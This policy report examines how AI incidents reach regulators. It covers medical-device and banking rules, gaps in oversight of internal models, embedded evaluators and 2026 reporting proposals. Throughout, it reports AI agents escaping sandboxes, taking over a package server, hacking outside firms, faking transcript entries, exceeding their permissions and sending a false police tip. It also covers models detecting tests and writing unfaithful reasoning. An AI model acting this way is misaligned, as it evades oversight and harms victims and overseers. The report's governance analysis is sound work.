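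Frequent changes make failures harder to trace. The FDA's malfunction rule depends on whether "this device or a similar device" would be likely to cause serious harm if the malfunction recurred. This is easier to judge for a thousand identical pumps than for a model that its developer updates every few weeks. A hospital may not know that the model behind its software changed between the error and the investigation. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that testing a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or changes by an outside company can alter its behaviour.

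Harm to strangers is easier to regulate for vehicles than for AI. NHTSA's rules protect pedestrians who have no contract with the carmaker, and a crash usually leaves a damaged car with a number plate at the scene. An AI agent can enter a stranger's server and leave only traces that look like a criminal's. Hugging Face was in roughly the position of a pedestrian hit by a car that nobody saw. Medical device failures are easier to trace to a company, because the hospital usually knows which machine it used and who made it.

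The separation between developer and user may be the hardest obstacle. A pump manufacturer designs the pump, sells it and receives complaints about it. With AI, one company may train the model, a second build a product on it, and a third use that product. Each sees only part of what happened, and the company closest to the victim usually knows least about why the model behaved as it did.

### The same model in a hospital and a bank

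Suppose a software vendor builds a medication assistant on a large developer's general-purpose model and sells it to a US hospital. The assistant is allowed to draft a patient's medication list, but a pharmacist must approve it. Using a permission that nobody has removed, the assistant enters a double dose of a blood thinner directly into the prescribing system. The patient bleeds internally and needs surgery.

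If the vendor sells the assistant as a medical device, the hospital has ten working days to tell the vendor about the injury. If the patient had died, the hospital would also have to tell the FDA. The vendor then has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it needs to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to others. The vendor must also investigate the cause and is expected to submit whatever it can learn by testing its own product, but it may not be able to get the developer's records unless the contract gives it access.

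The developer probably has no duty under the device rules. The Code of Federal Regulations treats a component maker as a manufacturer if the component is itself a device ready for use, which hardly describes a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 might apply because a patient has suffered bodily injury, provided the developer is large enough to be covered. But a court would have to treat an agent exceeding its permissions as "loss of control". The argument would be much weaker if the assistant had only suggested the wrong dose and a pharmacist had approved it. Even if SB 53 applied, the developer would first have to discover the incident, and the device rules don't require the vendor to tell it.

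If the pharmacist notices the dose in time, the hospital no longer has to report anything, but the vendor still does if it hears about the error. If the hospital had itself adapted an ordinary office agent for the job, there might be no medical device, and therefore no device report, whether or not the pharmacist noticed.

In the bank, an agent built on the same model answers customers' questions but has no authority to issue refunds. Over a weekend, it issues $200,000 in fee refunds that customers weren't owed. Nobody has broken into the bank's systems, and services continue normally, so the 36-hour rule probably doesn't apply. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that a bank may have to investigate and contain such an error, and compensate affected customers, even when its security monitoring finds no intrusion. An OCC examiner could treat the refunds as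 a control failure at the next examination.

The table shows how unevenly the duties fall.

| Event | Hospital or bank | Product vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medication assistant injures a patient | Tells the vendor within 10 working days | Tells the FDA within 30 days and investigates | No device duty; perhaps a report under SB 53 |
| A pharmacist catches the dose in time | No duty to report | Tells the FDA if it learns of the malfunction and a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm | No duty to report |
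| The bank's agent issues unauthorised refunds | Probably no duty to report; must manage the risk | Whatever its contract requires | Whatever its contract requires |

In banking, oversight reaches the AI developer mainly through its contract with the bank. Mayer Brown advises banks to require AI providers to report when an agent acts outside its authority, even if the breach is too small to bring a penalty. The National Law Review suggests terms covering model changes, audit rights and help with investigations. A large bank can probably get such terms, but a small one may have to accept the developer's standard contract. Its regulator would then learn about the developer's model only through the bank.

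Private reporting can also hide a pattern. If forty banks each lose a small amount to the same fault in the same model, each may treat its loss as a minor matter between itself and its supplier. Each bank may have a different supplier, so even the model's developer might never see all forty errors together.

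## Can an outside body detect what a developer has not noticed or disclosed?

Outside bodies can detect some failures that a developer has missed, but mostly after an agent has left the developer's network. To learn what happens inside that network, they need the developer's permission, an employee who will talk, or a legal power and enough information to use it. They may be missing a great deal of what happens there. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

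### From an agent's action to a regulator's knowledge

Six things have to happen before a regulator can reliably know what an agent did, and each went wrong at least once in 2026.

| Step | What has to happen | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The developer keeps an accurate log of the agent's actions | Some of the July agents faked entries in their transcripts |
| Monitoring | A person or program checks the log | Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police |
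| Recognition | Staff realise that they are looking at a failure | On 5 July, OpenAI's incident leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages |
| Escalation | Staff alert somebody who can stop the agent | The alert of 27 June reached the staff on call, who advised letting the test continue |
| Report | The developer tells the right authority | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion by emailing a public mailbox |
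| Verification | The authority checks the report against other evidence | California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public statements and redacted messages |

Reporting laws mainly govern the fifth step. If a developer's monitoring misses a problem, the developer has nothing to report, however short the deadline. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover the earlier steps, but are voluntary.

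A failure to verify a report is easy to overlook, because the authority that has it may think it already knows what happened. In California, the state sought more information. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the suit, the state accuses the company of stonewalling its inquiries (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

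The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case need not depend on whether the attack was reportable under SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report and notified affected organisations, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations. If Attorney General Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, an authority that can demand documents still lacked basic details of a well-known attack four months after it happened.

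### Three gaps in the oversight of internal use

Kwon and Casper suggest why regulators know so little about internal use. As of January 2026, before the year's best-known incidents, they compared the EU's rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In all four they found unclear scope, checks made at fixed points in time, and a lack of independent information. They blame assumptions that lawmakers took from product regulation, which treats the danger as starting when a company sells what it has developed.

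It is unclear which internal uses the laws cover, because a company can use a model for real work while still calling it research. The state laws do not define "extensive" internal use, and the EU Act excludes some research and testing. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but the ban that enforces this duty covers only release outside the company. A developer that kept its model in-house could refuse the request and keep using the model.

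Checks at fixed points suit products that rarely change. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, yet the developer has disclosed nothing because it judged each change too small to matter. The assessed model may also have become several versions for different jobs. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require would capture these changes only at intervals.

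Outside bodies have little independent information about internal models because they learn of them only from the developer. New York's law helps a little by requiring large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. The register will show which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally. California has no register. In the EU, developers must provide a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the developer's procedures.

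Among the incidents of 2026, the EU dispute over OpenAI's unreleased research model shows the kind of uncertainty about scope that Kwon and Casper predicted. Their analysis fits California less well, because the state's duty to report incidents does cover unreleased models. The main obstacle there was the amount of harm the law requires.

The better evidence on timing comes from Anthropic, where readers learned of a possible warning sign after newer models had finished training. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In August it published a report on its models' risks, including those from automating AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's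 models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, when Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

AI agents that escape generate plenty of signals for outsiders, as Hugging Face and Modal discovered. Kwon and Casper's analysis needs correcting on this point, because it says that purely internal systems generate none. It also needs correcting where it assumes that a developer knows what the regulator doesn't. Compulsory disclosure would have produced nothing during the week in July when OpenAI did not suspect its own agents.

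### Victims and outside researchers

According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators and companies that agents had breached. Its list does not include compulsory reports to a regulator, although several jurisdictions already require them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

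Victims can examine their own servers without any special legal power. But many have no duty to report what they find, and they have trouble identifying the intruder. The researchers who studied the hijacked German wiki were lucky that the edits were public and that the agents called themselves OpenAI systems.

Detection also depends on who the victim is. A school or small charity without monitoring like Hugging Face's might never notice that an agent had read some files and left. The incidents that victims discover will therefore tend to involve well-defended organisations or obvious damage.

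Outsiders can test a released model. In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that never leaves the developer's network.

### Employees

SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and to send monthly updates on the company's response. Kwon and Casper note that the protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains a package server and sees agents using it as a message board might not qualify. New York's law has no equivalent protections.

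Employees must also understand what they are seeing and accept some risk to their careers. At OpenAI on 27 June, employees did not understand what they were seeing, and legal protection cannot help when nobody has a concern to report.

A dispute at OpenAI in October concerned the second condition. The company fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

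Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But if employees believe they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, they will tell evaluators less, whether or not the belief is true. Evaluators are also private organisations, so a law that protects reports to public authorities would not necessarily protect an employee who confides in an evaluator.

### Confidential summaries and audits

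California and New York law clearly require developers to submit summaries of internal risk, even when nothing has gone wrong. But the state receives the developer's conclusions without the test results or logs behind them, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking whether a summary is accurate. A developer that has overlooked an escape will, in good faith, leave it out of the summary.

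An auditor can look at some of the evidence directly. Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only Illinois's requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors sooner, but no law enforces the promise.

An annual audit is badly timed for catching an individual escape, which may be over in days. Audits are better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as whether the company keeps usable logs, who receives an alert at night, and whether staff really pause a test when they can't explain a warning. An auditor who had reviewed how OpenAI handled alerts in June would have had grounds for criticism without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

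### Government tests before release

Pre-release testing in the United States relies on voluntary agreements. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024 and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. The executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

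Even so, the government has influence. Perez describes how OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that June, under protest, at the government's request. That same month, while officials were concerned with a model about to go on sale, agents in a test on OpenAI's own network took control of the company's package server.

Earlier in June, the Commerce Department used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government can evidently act within days of learning about a problem, but this problem was misuse, and it involved models that outsiders could already try.

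Testing finished models may be the wrong method for failures like the July attack. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the organisation, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons:

- some of the most severe risks arise while the developer is using a model internally, often long before release
- many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it
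- models may recognise that they are being tested

Apollo sells its expertise as an evaluator and has since joined OpenAI's programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its first two points fit the July attack closely. An outside tester with a copy of the unreleased model would still have learned nothing about the package server or the staff on call.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

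Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to unreleased models, training records and staff, but no law entitles them to be there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

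#### Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. In an earlier 11-week project, METR used access to internal data and staff to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before.

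METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and tell readers when a redaction mattered. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

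The project concerned the pace of research, not agents that exceed their instructions, and McCandlish described it as separate from the September pledge. METR's investigation of how Claude models got from test environments into outside organisations' systems will test the method more directly.

Anthropic's other choice of evaluator is harder to defend. The company's criteria call for evaluators that don't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid directly by it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is large enough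 not to depend on one client, but a damning report could still harm its business with Anthropic.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on two of the assessors' own statements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on two news reports, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

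| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developer's control, including during internal use | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and chooses which staff they may interview |
| Goodfire | Studies models' inner workings during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |
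| METR | Assesses models' behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring, with a focus on its largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | May not publish results about models used only internally |

The programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages matter because staff rely on what they tell one another to recognise and escalate problems. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it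 expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, still welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. That is fair, and some of the terms are good. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which access requests the company refused and how the refusals affected Transluce's conclusions.

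The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction for failures that start inside AI systems. Most of the July agents ran on such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but not the public. The published terms do not mention a regulator. An outside expert could therefore give a developer a serious finding in writing without any authority learning of it.

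### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they act. Evaluators want to read it because actions alone rarely reveal a model's purpose. The July agents' reasoning, for example, showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

But written reasoning is incomplete evidence. A model can act on considerations it never writes down, and what it does write may not match the computation that produced the action. Training can widen this gap if graders reward reasoning they like, because a model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better.

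Research gives some reason to expect the problem to grow. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave. The work also found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) continues. Neither finding shows that written reasoning has become useless, or measures how fast it is becoming less reliable. Apollo's pilot will examine whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

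For now, an investigator should treat an incriminating passage in a transcript as much stronger evidence than a clean transcript. If an agent writes about hiding its tracks, investigators can check what it wrote against network logs and other machines' records. When a transcript contains nothing suspicious, the agent may have done nothing wrong, or it may have left out what it did.

### Arguments against wider access

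The first objection is that developers hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge in their defence of SB 53. In the July attack, OpenAI's experts had the evidence but misjudged it, so their expertise did not guarantee detection. An outsider who knew the systems less well might have misjudged it too, but one with no deadline would have had less reason to let the test continue.

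Wider access also creates security risks. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may be more capable than any on sale, which makes it a target for competitors and foreign governments. Each evaluator given access is another person to vet, with an account to protect. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets and that a trusted intermediary would need secure premises and qualified staff. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors.

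These are good reasons to limit publication but weaker reasons to keep a regulator out, because other industries let officials check confidential information. American nuclear inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies give the FDA detailed trial protocols before they begin testing. An AI model is easier to steal than a reactor, which would justify stricter rules for inspectors at AI companies.

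The hardest objection to answer is that public agencies might not be able to use the information they receive. The EU's enforcing unit and CAISSI are both small, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's AI law, write that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that it was also unclear who would pay private evaluators.

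More staff would help only up to a point, because agents produce records much faster than people can read them. The outside investigators of the July attack used AI agents to do much of their reading. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing. An agency that obtained every log from a developer with tens of thousands of agents would have the same problem every week.

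## Which changes are proposed, and would they have caught the incidents of 2026?

Researchers, two AI developers, California's governor and Australia's government have proposed rules that would make developers report more of their own systems' failures. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ in which events a developer would have to report and in what an authority could do after receiving the report.

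### Wider reporting duties

In its September brief, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the US state and EU rules. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents that their models cause during training, evaluation or internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents would be easier to trace to whoever runs them. Governments would test "safe harbours", which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they made them and shared the lessons with the rest of the industry.

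Of these ideas, only better tracing would have helped Hugging Face during the week when it could not identify its intruder. But tracing would be hard to make reliable, because an agent using stolen credentials might hide or remove whatever identifies it.

Arnold and Llerena would replace the states' list of harms with a more general test, under which developers would report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risk. That could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if it hurt nobody. They would no longer have to establish that a model was deceptive before knowing whether to report.

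The test's weakness is that the developer has to judge what others would find surprising. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the package server since May, so by July they might not have found it surprising. Arnold and Llerena partly address this by proposing that an agency have limited power to write detailed rules. The agency could list the events that count and remove them once people understand them well.

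They would also give officials investigative powers, since nobody can list in advance every fact an investigation will need. Their questions about the July attack include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's August report addressed some of these questions, but OpenAI chose what to include.

On 21 August, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for a duty to disclose agents' hacks, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company defines these incidents narrowly. The conduct must be able to get around another organisation's security "and compromise the third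 party's confidential information". An agent that broke into a server but could reach nothing confidential would not meet this definition.

OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the company's conduct at the time but welcomed this request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

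### California's shutdown power

The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November go much further. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving companies to write their own (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

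CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees. The state would license the outside testers and might assign them to companies so that developers could not choose their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the testers would give regulators unredacted findings. California has lacked such information in its dispute with OpenAI.

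Officials could use the shutdown power only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control. An order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state emergency office would then investigate.

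The developer would remain responsible for containing its model, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. According to the Arabic-language news site Khaberni, companies would have to make preparations with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training and disable agents. Outside experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state's report acknowledges that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to stop.

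California could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, which would address the pace of research more than individual failures. The report does not recommend imposing a cap immediately. AI Special Session, a campaign for a special session of the legislature, objects in *Newsom* that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

Newsom's administration has drafted AI safety legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. That timetable looks doubtful. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing. The new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026)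 reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call any special session. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into the law".

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for companies that develop the most advanced models and wish to operate in the country. Piper Alderman lists six duties. Companies would have to:

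- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not published a draft law, a start date, or definitions of "incident" and "rapidly". The six duties match early advice that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister on 12 October.

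### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general AI law, but several have been proposed. The best documented is a draft that Anthropic has circulated privately among lawmakers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which summarises a Politico report, under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

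Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other federal body from halting a model's development, release or internal use. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the department, and registered evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of these kinds.

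The draft would also replace state rules on incident reporting, outside evaluation and risk disclosure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If Congress passed the draft, California could lose its wider reporting duty soon after adopting it.

Critics consider Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considers the draft weaker, but called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered.

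Hashim's objection has some merit, because the government has already intervened without meeting any such threshold. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so Anthropic has a direct interest in a rule that sends such decisions to a judge. There is also a reasonable case for judicial control, since officials gave little public explanation for the suspension. Anthropic's draft would require both a judge's approval and an extremely high level of danger, and the danger requirement would exclude incidents like those of 2026.

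On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic would revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash. In mid-November, lawmakers were still debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights.

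All these bills are unlikely to pass. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says supporters of strong rules don't have the votes to overcome a presidential veto. From what he has heard in Washington, he also thinks Congress won't override state laws before the newly elected members take office. Wiblin is campaigning for California's plan, so he may be too optimistic about the state's freedom to act.

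### Four cases

The table shows whether each proposal would have required the developer to report four of the year's events. They include the July attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent getting around the blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the false tip that an Anthropic model under test sent to the Philadelphia police in July.

The fourth case is the takeover of OpenAI's package server on 26 June. Under the federal agencies' October definition, this was already a control incident because the agents had compromised the company's safeguards. Under a law that counts only harm to people and property, it would be a near miss, because nobody outside OpenAI is known to have been harmed by it at the time.

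| Proposal | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal | False police tip | Package-server takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI's request | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| California's recommendations | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia's planned law | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
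| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

The row for OpenAI assumes that developers would have to report what their monitoring found. Its definition closely fits the July attack, in which the agents bypassed Hugging Face's security and copied private material. At Medicare, the agent bypassed a control but saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names, which may not count as confidential. The police tip involved no security control. Almost any agent with internet access can message a stranger, so a definition built around hacking will miss many unwanted actions.

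California's row has many gaps because the public summary of the state's proposal to expand reporting doesn't specify which incidents would be added. The state cites escapes from test environments as a reason for acting, so the new duty would presumably cover the July attack. Australia's review named both misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents as possible triggers for reporting, which would cover the intrusion at Medicare. It is unclear whether a developer would have to tell the Australian government about an agent that misled the police in Philadelphia or broke into a company based abroad.

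The threshold in Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws. If the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does too, the July attack would raise the same doubts about deception as it does under SB 53, and the two smaller cases would probably fall outside the definition. The draft's power to block a model would almost certainly not have applied to any of the four incidents. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out, none of the incidents that developers have disclosed caused damage or deaths on the scale required to use that power.

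California's proposed 48-hour reporting deadline would have made the most difference in the package server incident. If OpenAI's staff had treated the alert of 27 June as a reportable event, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 29 June, twelve days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production servers. Under the current 15-day deadline, it could have waited until 12 July, the day after they entered. If the 48 hours had run from 5 July, when staff found signs of a full takeover, the report would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its tests.

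For the other three cases the shorter deadline would have changed less:

- OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day.
- OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in August and told Australia on 10 September. A 48-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by at least eight days, though still to well after the intrusion in June.
- Anthropic took about two months to notice the police tip and told the police soon afterwards.

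California's proposed shutdown power would not have stopped the July attack once it was under way, because nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. The state's best chance to use it would have been in the days before the attack, but it would have needed compelling evidence of a serious danger. That evidence would have had to come from OpenAI, whose own incident leaders did not think the agents' messages were important. Ordering OpenAI to keep the tests paused until somebody had confirmed that containment worked would have been a modest demand, but the proposal lets the state intervene only in emergencies. OpenAI might also have said that it had the problem under control, as it evidently believed.

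### Near misses and trivial reports

Arnold and Llerena argue for early reports because a government learns little from a notice of a disaster that is already well known. The same argument applies to near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, and includes events that could have caused harm but did not. It examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, and considers both thresholds for mandatory reporting and voluntary channels for incidents below them.

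The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, prefers voluntary sharing for less severe events. AI agents make it more likely that people will miss serious reports among trivial ones, because agents can produce minor violations faster than people can read about them.

The only available count suggests that developers might file fewer reports than feared. California says OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A small office could manage a few dozen reports a year from each large developer. But the number of reports depends on what counts as one incident. The agents' takeover of the German wiki could be one incident or, if each edit counts, thousands.

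Arnold and Llerena propose a way to limit the volume of reports. Developers would send a brief notice of an urgent event first and a full account after dealing with it. For other events, they could file periodic reports that combine and anonymise many events. Periodic reports would have suited the repeated misuse of OpenAI's package server in May and June, since the pattern was more informative than any single message. Someone at the company would still have to recognise which events were urgent.

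A legal duty to report near misses cannot make staff understand what they are seeing, so the rules will work better if they name observable events, such as unauthorised internet access or an agent's use of credentials that nobody gave it, than if they require staff to judge whether an event carried a foreseeable risk. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff thought the test could safely continue. Had the law required them to report any case in which agents took control of a server, they could have complied without understanding the danger.

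### Legal protection for candid reports

An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, because a candid report can become evidence in court. It also suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they participated in good faith. GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours in pilot schemes before relying on them.

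California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the novelty of a technology "doesn't mean the people behind it are above the law". His lawsuit also shows why companies worry, because it draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of erring on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. Two months later, the state was using some of OpenAI's published material against the company.

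But the suit also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Fuller answers to the state might have prevented that complaint, though they could also have provided evidence for others. So it is hard to tell whether the case will lead developers to disclose less or more.

Australia's "limited use" rules offer a compromise, because they protect what a company voluntarily discloses without excusing what it did. The parliamentary committee recommended expanding these protections to developers of advanced AI, but the government's announcement of the new law didn't mention them. Because the new law would make notification compulsory, its drafters will also have to decide whether compulsory reports deserve the same protection as voluntary ones.

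Protecting the report but not the conduct it describes seems the most defensible version. An agency could not use a developer's notice as a confession, but victims could still sue and investigators could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A general exemption from liability would give up much more accountability, and would also protect a company that reported promptly after ignoring warnings for weeks.

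### New and existing regulators

Australia has concluded that it needs a specialised regulator. The Medicare case supports this, because OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox and no Australian body had clear responsibility for the incident. A single authority would give developers one place to report, and could build knowledge of failures that cross from health into banking or policing.

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing agencies and laws. A bank examiner already knows which payments are dangerous, and a new agency would take years to learn this. California's proposal falls between these two approaches. It would give new powers to an existing emergency office and have licensed private bodies do much of the technical work.

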